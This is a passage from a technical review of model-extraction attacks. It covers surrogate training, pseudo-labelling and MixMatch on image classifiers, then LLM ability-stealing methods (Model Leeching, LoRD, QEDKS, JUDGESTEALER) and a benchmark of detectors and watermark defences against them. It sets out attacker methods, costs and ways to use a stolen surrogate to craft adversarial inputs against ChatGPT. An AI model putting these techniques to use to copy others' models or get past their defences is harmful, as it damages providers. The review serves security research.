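| Victim: SimpleNet → pretrained ResNet-34 | +1.4 | +3.7 |

With few queries, the choice of surrogate mattered most. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.5% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while SimpleNet needed between 10,000 and 20,000 to match it. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, because all of the ResNet surrogates and none of the SimpleNet ones were pretrained. Pretraining probably accounts for most of the gap, since SimpleNet and ResNet-34 victims trained from scratch were within two points of each other.

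Active learning helped most at 10,000 queries, where it added 3 to 5 points depending on the victim. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes reduced fidelity, and at 45,000 it would have used the whole pool.

A larger surrogate wasn't reliably better. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate did better than a ResNet-34 surrogate even when the victim was a ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore advise attackers to choose a surrogate architecture that suits the amount and difficulty of their own data, not the victim's size.

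They also advise training the surrogate the same way as the victim, though their results support this advice less well. With 45,000 Stable Diffusion images, a SimpleNet surrogate reached 68% fidelity to the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch and 51% to the pretrained one. But with the same number of images, the pretrained surrogates had higher fidelity than SimpleNet to every victim, including those trained from scratch.

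A pretrained surrogate model lets the attacker benefit from data that other people collected. *I Stolenly Swear* (Oliynyk et al.) argues that researchers should treat a pretrained model as part of what the attacker knows, and notes that papers often don't report whether the surrogate was pretrained. Like CIFAR-10, ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned much of the CIFAR-10 task. ImageNet pretraining would probably help less in copying a classifier of unusual medical scans.

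Widening the surrogate can also help. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each layer of the surrogate five times as many units as the victim's. In the ActiveThief attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised fidelity from 83.54% to 87.34% with the same queries, but computing time rose from about 11 hours to 19. A deeper surrogate reached only 80.80%. Their full method, which also estimates some of the victim's parameters before training, reached 87.86%, but the estimation took 20,000 extra queries.

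Augmentation creates more training examples by altering each queried image, such as by mirroring it or shifting it a few pixels, and reusing the victim's answer. It uses no extra queries unless the attacker sends the altered copies to the victim, as IDEAL's code did. The attacker has to assume that the victim would give the altered image the same answer. This is usually safe for a mirrored frog, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and near a decision boundary even a small shift can change the victim's answer.

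### Does the victim's accuracy limit fidelity?

Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's fidelity can't exceed the victim's accuracy, because surrogates learn a victim's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and a surrogate of the same architecture as the victim, they found, in percent:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity | Correct answers copied | Errors copied |
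|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76 | 90.61 | 94.83 | 43.57 |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 93.61 | 93.50 | 98.44 | 21.13 |
| Pretrained ResNet-34 | 97.14 | 96.84 | 98.18 | 51.40 |

If a is the victim's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the surrogate copies, and e the share of its errors that the surrogate copies, then

fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·e

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, this is 0.9361 × 0.9844 + 0.0639 × 0.2113, or 93.5%. A more accurate victim makes fewer errors for the surrogate to copy, so the surrogate can reach high fidelity just by learning the task well.

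However, fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, a. This happens when the victim's errors that the surrogate copies outnumber the correct answers it misses, that is, when (1 − a)·e > a·(1 − c). In the same study, a pretrained ResNet-34 copied SimpleNet with 91.95% fidelity, slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%.

Xiao and colleagues combined their training method with DFME, the data-free attack, and reached 98.99% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 90.13% accurate. The two models disagreed on about 1% of the test images, so the surrogate must have copied about 90% or more of the victim's errors. The attack used soft labels and 50 million queries. The victim's accuracy is therefore not a strict limit on fidelity, though it is a reasonable guide to the fidelity an attacker can expect from a modest number of hard labels.

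An attacker can also steal a model without copying its errors. The pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate was 96.67% accurate, while the victim that labelled its training data was 93.61% accurate. The surrogate most likely did better because of what it had learned from ImageNet.

### Pseudo-labelling

An attacker with a large pool and a small budget has many inputs left over when the queries run out. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled inputs together, so the leftovers can still be useful. Its simplest form is pseudo-labelling:

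1. The attacker spends the query budget and trains a surrogate on the victim's answers.
2. They run the surrogate on every remaining input in the pool.
3. If the surrogate gives one class a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95, they record that class as the input's label.
4. They train the surrogate again on the victim's answers and the new labels, and repeat from step 2.

In a made-up example, an attacker has 50,000 images and the victim's answers for 250 of them. If 20,000 of the remaining images pass the threshold and 97% of their labels match the victim's, the attacker gains 19,400 good labels and 600 bad ones without another query. The bad labels can do lasting damage because further training makes the surrogate more confident in them. A higher threshold admits fewer errors but leaves more images unused.

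A surrogate can learn from its own predictions when inputs of the same class lie close together, with gaps between the classes. Training on its confident predictions moves the decision boundary out of crowded regions and into the gaps, which also corrects some of its earlier mistakes. If the classes overlap, there is no such gap, and this training may make the surrogate less accurate.

Pseudo-labelling and active learning work well together, since the attacker can query the inputs the surrogate is uncertain about and pseudo-label the ones it is confident about. But pseudo-labels give no information about mistakes specific to the victim, which the attacker can learn only from the victim's answers.

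### MixMatch with 250 queries

Jagielski and colleagues used a more elaborate method called MixMatch. As *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes it, MixMatch makes several altered versions of each unlabelled image and uses the surrogate's predictions for them to guess one label, a list of probabilities with low entropy. For example, if the surrogate gives two versions of an image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for cat and the rest for dog, the averages are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Squaring both numbers and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 0.84 and 0.16, which favours cat more strongly. MixMatch then blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, such as 80% of one and 20% of the other. It uses separate loss terms for the labelled and unlabelled images.

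The attacker had all of each victim's training images but not their labels. One victim was trained on 73,257 photographs of house numbers and was 97.36% accurate. The other was trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and was 95.75% accurate. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy and then its fidelity, in percent.

| Victim's task | Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 250 | 79.25 / 79.48 | 95.82 / 96.38 |
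| House numbers | 1,000 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 96.87 / 97.45 |
| House numbers | 4,000 | 94.25 / 94.71 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35 / 53.61 | 87.98 / 88.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 90.63 / 91.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51 / 87.37 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries did better than ordinary training with 4,000, a more than sixteenfold reduction in queries and far more than selection rules achieve on the same dataset. But a victim model nearly always classifies its own training images correctly, so its 250 answers must have been almost identical to the true labels. Someone who labelled 250 images by hand and ran MixMatch on the rest would probably have got much the same model without querying a victim.

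A larger experiment by the same team did compare the victim's answers with true labels. The victim was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, and the attacker had the public ImageNet photographs, which belong to 1,000 classes. For the unlabelled images, the researchers used an extra training task in which the surrogate has to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This needs no labels but teaches the network to recognise shapes. With labels for 10% of the images, or about 130,000 queries, the larger of two surrogates had the following top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose true class is among its five most probable:

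| Labels for 10% of the images | Labelled images only | With the rotation task on unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own | 83.50% | 85.10% |
| Victim's soft labels | 84.81% | 86.17% |

Training on the victim's answers scored about 1.3 points higher than training on the true labels, and the unlabelled images added about another 1.3. The victim had learned from far more data than the attacker held, so its scores contained information that ImageNet's labels lacked. The attacker needed only five scores per image for this, and reached 85.00% without the rotation task. The smaller surrogate gained less than a point from either the victim's answers or the unlabelled images.

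### The argument of *Beyond Labeling Oracles*

Shafran and colleagues argue that most reported efficiency in extraction comes from data the attacker already has. Attackers with enough data similar to the victim's training set need the victim only for labels, which they may be able to get elsewhere. Without such data, they need either very many queries or a victim whose answers to unrelated inputs happen to be informative.

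Unrelated inputs may not help the attacker. Suppose the victim's boundary is a straight line and all realistic inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the line continues unchanged outside that range, any two points on it reveal the whole boundary. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of the range, the attacker needs at least six points. More bends outside the range increase that number further, even though the boundary for realistic inputs is the same. An attacker who doesn't know which range matters has to learn the whole boundary.

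In the main experiments, the attacker received soft labels and held a random share of the victim's training data. The victims were the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 95.54% accuracy, and a version of BERT that judges how two sentences are logically related, with 83.64%. Training only on the victim's answers for the data held gave:

| Share of training data held | CIFAR-10 | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
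| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |

The researchers then added other inputs until the number of queries matched the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, these were random images, house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. They also tried DFME with 20 million extra queries. The additions raised accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of it. On easier tasks, such as recognizing house numbers, 5% of the training data alone was enough to make a good copy.

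Shafran and colleagues tested how far the attacks rely on unrelated inputs by altering the victim models. Whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold, the altered model returned a plausible but false answer, chosen so that similar inputs got consistent answers. Extra queries then helped less, and some surrogates trained with them were less accurate than those trained without them. The effect was weaker on text, where even meaningless sequences of real words resembled the training data enough to get confident answers.

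The alteration also made the victims less accurate at their own task. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% with a confidence threshold of 75%, and to 60.4% with a threshold of 95%. Shafran and colleagues present the alteration as a test, not a defence. It shows that attacks would fail if victims' answers to unrelated inputs revealed nothing, but ordinary victims' answers do reveal something. An attacker with 500 training images and 49,500 images of house numbers extracted a 75%-accurate copy of the unaltered CIFAR-10 classifier. The conclusion that no attacker can save on both data and queries therefore holds only for victims whose answers to unrelated inputs are uninformative.

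Their estimate of how rarely random inputs hit the useful region is also fragile. They count an input as useful if the victim's confidence exceeds 90%. For CIFAR-10, 0.00001% of random inputs meet that threshold after an adjustment that makes the victim less confident, compared with 59% without the adjustment.

The broader claim about data is better supported. Oliynyk and colleagues found that, using the same pretrained ResNet-18, 1,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images gave higher fidelity than 45,000 with Stable Diffusion images against all three victims. Their best surrogates from Stable Diffusion images still reached about 79% accuracy with 10,000 queries and none of the victim's data. But like the attack of Shi and colleagues, these attacks relied on prior data indirectly, through pretrained models.

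### Good data but no labels

Shafran and colleagues suggest that the victim may not be the cheapest source of labels. They estimate that labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images on Amazon's labelling service would cost $2,400, or $0.04 per image. An attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction is just below that limit, and Google's $0.0005 is about four times that limit.

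For small budgets, the comparison favours querying the victim:

| Labels needed for CIFAR-10 | From the victim, at $0.0005 | From people, at $0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (MixMatch) | $0.13 | $10 |
| 5,000 (10% of the training images) | $2.50 | $200 |
| 50,000 (all the training images) | $25 | $2,000 |

The victim's labels are eighty times cheaper, but an attacker who needs only 250 of them saves less than ten dollars. Semi-supervised learning makes extraction cheaper, but it also makes training a model without extraction cheaper, so extraction is almost pointless for tasks like this one.

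The argument of *Beyond Labeling Oracles* is strongest when anyone can label the data and the attacker wants accuracy. It is weaker when labels require expertise, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge for medical data. Suppose a company needs labels for 4,000 of its scans and a specialist charges $20 per scan. Hiring the specialist would cost $80,000. Querying a rival's diagnostic model instead might cost a few dollars, and would give the company the benefit of the rival's labelling.

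The victim can also provide more information than ordinary labels if it has learned from better data, as in the ImageNet experiment. For reconnaissance, human labels can't replace the victim's answers, because they don't reveal the victim's mistakes. Shafran and colleagues studied only accuracy, so their findings don't cover reconnaissance.

### A fair test of a saving

Suppose a new attack reaches 87% accuracy with 1,000 selected queries, while an older one needed 20,000 random queries for the same accuracy. The new attack also uses a pretrained surrogate and a pool of unlabelled images, which the older one lacked. It needs only a twentieth of the queries, but the comparison doesn't show which of these differences produced the reduction.

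To find out, a researcher has to train the same surrogate, with the same pretraining, unlabelled images and training method, in three ways: without any of the victim's answers, with answers to random queries, and with answers to selected queries. The surrogate without answers can learn from public labelled images or from generated images with their class names, as in the Stable Diffusion attack. The results might look like this, with all numbers invented:

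| Queries | No victim answers | Random queries | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The surrogate is 78% accurate before the first query. After 1,000 queries, it reaches 86% with random selection and 87% with the selection rule. Random selection would need about 1,500 queries to reach 87%, so the rule saves roughly 500 queries, or a third. The much larger reduction, from 20,000 queries to 1,500, comes from pretraining and unlabelled data. If accuracy varies by a point or two between runs, the researcher needs several runs with each method to show that the rule saves any queries.

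The surrogate trained without the victim's answers is just as important for judging fidelity. If the victim is 95% accurate and this surrogate is 78% accurate, both must be right on at least 95 + 78 − 100 = 73% of the test inputs. They agree on those inputs, so the surrogate's fidelity is at least 73% even though it never queried the victim.

If the aim is theft, the researcher should also train the surrogate on the same number of true labels, as Shafran and colleagues did. If it does equally well with these, querying the victim has saved only the cost of labelling.

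## Extracting the abilities of language models with small budgets

An attacker who wants to copy a language model usually starts from an open model, called the surrogate, that can already translate, answer exam questions and write code. Recovering a commercial model's last layer took millions of queries, but some papers claim to copy a particular ability with a few hundred, or even 16. The surrogate already had part of that ability, so judging these claims requires knowing how it scored before the attack.

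### What a text answer teaches

A surrogate that learns from text has to predict each token of the victim's answer from the query and the tokens before it. For a query q and an answer r of n tokens, the training loss is

loss = −[ln s(r₁ | q) + ln s(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + ln s(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

where s(…) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the token that actually came next. An answer of 300 tokens gives 300 predictions to learn from, while a hard label gives one.

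A capable surrogate learns very little from most of these predictions. A token to which it assigned a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the loss, while one to which it assigned 0.05 adds 3.0, about 58 times as much. The surprising tokens may contain a fact or reasoning step that the surrogate lacked, but they may also just reflect the victim's usual wording.

The attacker also has to decide what to ask about, because a general language model, unlike a classifier of handwritten digits, has no fixed list of tasks. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) compared strategies for getting a model to reveal as much distinct, valid knowledge as possible. Recursive taxonomy, which keeps dividing a subject into narrower topics, worked best. *MapSteal* (2026), an extraction method, also works recursively. It starts from a fixed set of root topics, shares its queries fairly among them, and uses each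 answer to propose further questions. Its budget counts only usable answers, so a reply in the wrong format and the retry that follows cost the attacker money without counting against the budget.

### From BERT services to ChatGPT

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied BERT-based models that each did one task, such as finding the words in a passage that answer a question. Their queries were sequences of random words, arranged by simple rules to suit the task. About 88,000 such queries produced a question-answering surrogate with an F1 score of 79.1, compared with the victim's 90.6. F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct one. Using passages from Wikipedia instead raised the surrogate's score to 86.1.

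Random words work surprisingly well, given that random pixels fail completely on CIFAR-10. The survey *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) attributes the result to transfer learning, in which developers adapt a pretrained model to their own task. The attacker can start from a similar pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about language.

Krishna and colleagues also studied which nonsense queries were useful. They compared the answers of five versions of the victim, trained with different random starting values. Queries on which the versions agreed made better training data than a random sample, and queries on which they disagreed made worse data. The entropy rule for image pools instead favours uncertain inputs, but on nonsense text, disagreement probably means that the answer is arbitrary. This finding helps explain the attack, but an attacker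 can't use it to select queries without having several versions of the victim.

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) attacked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo with queries from SQuAD, a public dataset of about 100,000 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. They collected 83,335 usable answers in 48 hours for $50. The other 16,665 requests ended in API errors or faulty replies. They trained six small pretrained models on 76,130 of the usable answers and kept the remaining 7,205 for testing.

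The best surrogate, RoBERTa Large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Measured against SQuAD's own answers, it scored 75%, slightly above ChatGPT's 74%. But Birch and colleagues also trained the six models on SQuAD's answers instead of ChatGPT's, and these baselines were about as accurate as the surrogates. The surrogates resembled ChatGPT more closely, with an exact-match similarity up to 10.49% higher than the baselines'. Spending the $50 therefore made the models somewhat more like ChatGPT but little or no more accurate. Birch and colleagues compare the $50 with an estimated $3,600 for human labels, but SQuAD's human labels already existed and were free.

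The surrogate's added fidelity made it useful for preparing attacks. Birch and colleagues used it to find misleading sentences that caused wrong answers when added to a passage, which raised the attack's success rate against ChatGPT by 11%.

### LoRD's preference training

Commercial language models go through a further stage of training after they have learned to predict text. In this stage, called alignment, developers reward the answers that people prefer. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argued that a surrogate should learn in a similar way instead of only imitating the victim's text. An attacker has no human ratings, so their method, LoRD, uses the victim's answer to choose between two answers from the surrogate:

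1. The attacker collects the victim's answer r to a query.
2. The surrogate generates two answers of its own.
3. After a training step, the attacker checks how the probability of each answer has changed.
4. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the preferred answer a⁺, and the other becomes the rejected answer a⁻.
5. Further training widens the gap between them.

For example, if training towards the victim's answer makes one candidate 50% more likely and the other 20% less likely, the first is probably closer to what the victim would write. Before a final rescaling, the loss for one query is

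loss = −[ln s(a⁺ | q) − ln s(a⁻ | q)] − clip(ln s(r | q) − ln s(a⁻ | q))

The first part favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the second favours the victim's answer over the rejected one. The clip function limits the size of the second part to keep training stable. If the better candidate doesn't pass a fixed threshold, the victim's answer replaces it.

LoRD generates its candidates without any queries, and Liang and colleagues base their claim of efficiency on this. They reason that plain imitation would need on the order of V^(N_Q) · V^(N_R) queries to cover every possible query and answer, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, N_Q the number in a query and N_R the number in an answer. LoRD explores the answers by itself, which replaces the second factor with a constant. However, the first factor alone is far larger than any query budget, so the formula doesn't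 predict how many queries LoRD saves in practice.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the victim and Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the surrogate. Translation was scored with BLEU-4, which measures how much the sequences of up to four words in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was scored by accuracy.

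| Task | Queries | Untouched surrogate | Plain imitation | LoRD | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| PIQA | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

Plain imitation accounts for most of the improvement in every row. On PIQA, it added 13.8 points and LoRD added another 2.5. On summarisation, Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two methods.

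Sixteen translations can show a model that already reads Czech what kind of output to produce, but they can't teach a model the language. Sixteen human translations might have worked equally well, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this. They did find that surrogates learned from a few examples and improved only slightly afterwards, and that weaker starting models made worse surrogates. Even a surrogate with 30 billion parameters did worse on Russian than one with 1.3 billion did on German. The researchers attribute this to how much of each language the surrogates had already learned.

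The claim that LoRD needs 87% fewer queries comes from PIQA alone, so it may not hold for other tasks. Liang and colleagues increased the number of queries until each method stopped improving, and LoRD levelled off much earlier. The size of the saving therefore depends on how one decides when a noisy curve has levelled off.

Their use of "fidelity" is also confusing. They divide the surrogate's score by the victim's, both measured against the correct answers, so a surrogate can have a fidelity of 100% without sharing any of the victim's mistakes. On PIQA, LoRD's surrogate reached 95% by this measure, but it was already at 75% before the extraction.

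### Exploring a specialist domain with 500 queries

QEDKS is a method for copying a model's knowledge of a field such as medicine. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, designed it for an attacker who has no list of the field's terms and no documents about it. It begins with a few open-ended questions, extracts terms from the answers, and creates four questions about each term, on its definition, its types, its function and the larger thing it belongs to. It then repeats a loop:

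1. The surrogate answers the questions in the queue, and the attacker sends the victim the one on which the surrogate is least certain.
2. If the two models' answers differ too much in meaning, the attacker asks the victim for a correction.
3. If the victim's answer covers several subjects, the attacker splits it and adds a follow-up question about each part.
4. At regular intervals, the attacker picks a question from the topic with the least coverage so far.
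5. The surrogate trains on the answers collected.

The measure of uncertainty is perplexity. For a surrogate's answer a of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln s(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁))

If the surrogate gives each token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Like the entropy rule for images, this rule selects inputs the surrogate is uncertain about without using any queries.

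Li and colleagues gave their method and two earlier ones 500 queries each. The victim was GPT-4.1. The accuracies of the surrogates based on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were:

| Test | Untouched surrogate | EvoKD | Model Leeching | QEDKS | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 49.0 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
| Biomedical research questions | 55.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
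| Chemical–protein relations | 24.7 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| Central bank statements | 41.0 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| Financial headlines | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

QEDKS improved on the unmodified surrogate by 12.0 points on average. Model Leeching, which here meant sending ordinary questions from public datasets in no particular order, improved on it by 9.7 points. About four fifths of QEDKS's gain therefore required no exploration or scheduling. With Gemma 2 9B as the surrogate, QEDKS came first on all six tests.

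Some of the paper's claims don't match its numbers. According to the text, QEDKS scored 59.5% on the medical exam with 30% of its queries, more than either competitor scored with all 500, but the table gives EvoKD 60.5%. Removing uncertainty-based scheduling was, according to the text, especially harmful on central bank statements, but it lowered the score there by 0.1 points. Removing the follow-up questions had a more consistent effect, lowering scores by 2.9 points on the medical exam and 1.8 on central bank statements.

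The budget is also unclear. In the published algorithm, each of the 500 rounds includes one query to the victim, but requests for corrections are additional queries that aren't counted. If every answer needed correcting, the attacker would send 1,000 queries, plus those used to find the first terms. It is also unclear how the attack reached medicine or finance, since GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose model and open-ended questions that mention no field would be unlikely to lead it to either one.

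Like the LoRD experiments, these included no surrogate trained on the same number of answers from another source for comparison. Models without further training often lose points because they don't follow a test's format, which may partly explain the large gains on chemical–protein relations, where all three methods added at least 15 points.

### Reusing scores as comparisons

Companies also use language models to judge other models' answers. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied this ability from models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with budgets of roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. A judge may score one answer, choose the better of two, or rank a list. To save queries, the attacker collects only scores and derives the choices and rankings from them. Ten scored answers to the same question can be paired to give up to 45 comparisons.

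This works if the judge is consistent. In tests on several judges, comparisons derived from scores matched direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average. The best surrogates reached 73.3% accuracy on scores, 87.0% on comparisons and 71.6% on rankings. The derived comparisons contain only information from the scores, in the form that the surrogate needs.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

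The original papers on LoRD, QEDKS and Model Leeching used different victims, surrogates, queries and budgets. In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested these three attacks and three others with Llama 3.3 70B as the victim and Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate, both already trained to follow instructions. Four of the attacks drew on the same pool of 100,000 queries, of which 80% were real users' requests to chatbots and the rest came from eleven public datasets. Model Leeching put its own template around queries from the pool, and QEDKS generated its queries during the attack.

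The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the surrogate to imitate the victim's full answers. SODA adds a second stage in which the surrogate learns to prefer the victim's answers to its own. GAD trains another network to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the victim's, and trains the surrogate to make its answers harder to distinguish.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on six public tests, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). They measured fidelity by comparing the victim's and surrogate's answers to 3,000 other prompts with BERTScore, which estimates similarity in meaning. On their scale, identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that have already occurred in it. The results with 1,000 queries were:

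| Attack | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average of six tests (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 58.47 | 85.06 | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 58.64 | 84.84 | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 63.35 | 77.48 | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 58.52 | 84.08 | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 46.40 | 84.46 | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 35.10 | 86.05 | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

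Plain imitation matched the best of the elaborate methods in average accuracy and clearly beat LoRD and GAD. GAD was best at arithmetic but worst on average, and more than half of the four-token sequences in its output were repeated. Model Leeching trains only on the victim's final answer, without the explanation. It did best on MMLU, where a short answer is enough, and worst on GSM8K, where working through the steps helps. It also had by far the lowest fidelity, because its surrogate learned to answer briefly while the victim wrote at length.

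The benchmark tested simplified versions of LoRD and QEDKS. Liu and colleagues ran LoRD for one training period instead of the 512 that Liang and colleagues had used. They also turned off QEDKS's perplexity-based scheduling and tested it on general questions instead of questions from a specialist field. The benchmark therefore shows that these simplified versions gain nothing over plain imitation on general tasks, but it doesn't show that the original methods fail.

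Four of the attacks also ran with 100 and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

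Using 100 times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered the accuracy of the other three methods. SeqKD's fidelity fell by more than half at 10,000 queries, while its repetition rose from 12% to 46%. The repetition suggests that something went wrong in training, because 10,000 of the victim's answers contain at least as much information as the first 1,000.

### The missing score of the untouched surrogate

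Neither these tables nor the appendix give scores for the untouched Llama 3.1 8B or the victim, so the benchmark doesn't directly show how much any attack improved the surrogate.

The training settings allow an estimate of the surrogate's scores before extraction. SeqKD trained the surrogate on its data once, in batches of 32 and with a low learning rate, so 100 queries gave only three or four small updates, which can hardly have changed it much. The scores at that budget, 60.70% accuracy and 0.343 fidelity, are therefore probably close to those of the untouched model. If so, no attack raised average accuracy by more than about a point at any budget, several lowered it, and fidelity barely rose.

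Differences of a point or two may also be due to chance. In another experiment in the benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained a SeqKD surrogate with the same pair of models and 1,000 queries. It scored 58.29%, nearly three points below its score in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is larger than the differences between the top four attacks.

The appendix does give a score for the untouched surrogate in the tests of defences, which used other models. There the victim was Qwen2.5 72B and the surrogate was Qwen2.5 7B, a base model without training to follow instructions. One defence measured how often various models gave the same answer as the victim to 508 multiple-choice questions:

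| Model | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untouched | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SeqKD | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SODA | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, never used in an attack | 70.5% |

After 1,000 queries of plain imitation, the surrogate agreed with the victim slightly less than before. QEDKS raised agreement by 19 points, the clearest sign in the benchmark that an attack improved a surrogate. But the instruction-trained version of the same small model, which anyone can download, agreed with the victim far more often than any surrogate did.

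QEDKS also had the highest average accuracy with the Qwen models, at 63.34% compared with 57.62% for SeqKD, although it did worse than SeqKD with the Llama models. Its better queries may explain this, but its training settings may too. QEDKS used a learning rate ten times as high as SeqKD's and went through its data twice. A base model has much more to learn about answering questions than one already trained to follow instructions, so heavier training would help it more.

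### Detection and other defences in the benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with the Qwen models and 1,000 queries. Three examine the queries in groups of 50. MMD compares each group's distribution with that of ordinary traffic, SEAT looks for suspiciously similar queries, and PRADA checks whether the distances between queries follow the usual pattern.

| Detector | SeqKD groups flagged | QEDKS groups flagged | Ordinary groups flagged |
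|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT detected QEDKS every time, probably because its questions about definitions, types and functions follow a few fixed patterns. SeqKD's queries were mostly real users' requests and looked like ordinary traffic. The false alarm rates are very rough because there were only four groups of ordinary queries, and PRADA's 25% means that it wrongly flagged one of them.

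Three other defences, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, alter the victim's answers to make them less useful for training. ADS lowered the accuracy of QEDKS's surrogate from 63.34% to 59.83%, but slightly raised that of SODA's. DOGe lowered the accuracy of SeqKD's surrogate by about a point and raised that of QEDKS's by 0.4 points. Trace Rewriting lowered the accuracy of all three surrogates by less than a point each. Judging by the agreement scores, the surrogates of SeqKD and SODA may have learned little even from the unaltered answers, which would leave little accuracy for the defences to remove.

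Three other defences put a hidden statistical signal into the answers that a surrogate trained on them is meant to reproduce. None worked reliably. The test for one of them, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for QEDKS's surrogate, which looks like extremely strong evidence of copying. The result was practically the same when the surrogate had trained on answers without any signal, so a provider relying on this test would have accused the attacker on false grounds. Rewording the answers before training weakened some detector scores for SeqKD's surrogates, but it also reduced their fidelity by more than half.

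The last defence, DuFFin, uses the agreement scores above to decide whether one model derives from another. An extracted surrogate scored higher than an unrelated model in only two of twelve pairings, while guessing would average six. The agreement of the instruction-trained Qwen model shows that two models can give the same answers because they come from the same developer.

### A thousand examples of reasoning

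Other research has produced large gains from about 1,000 examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. Training raised the model's score in a 2024 American mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported similarly large gains from about 800 examples.

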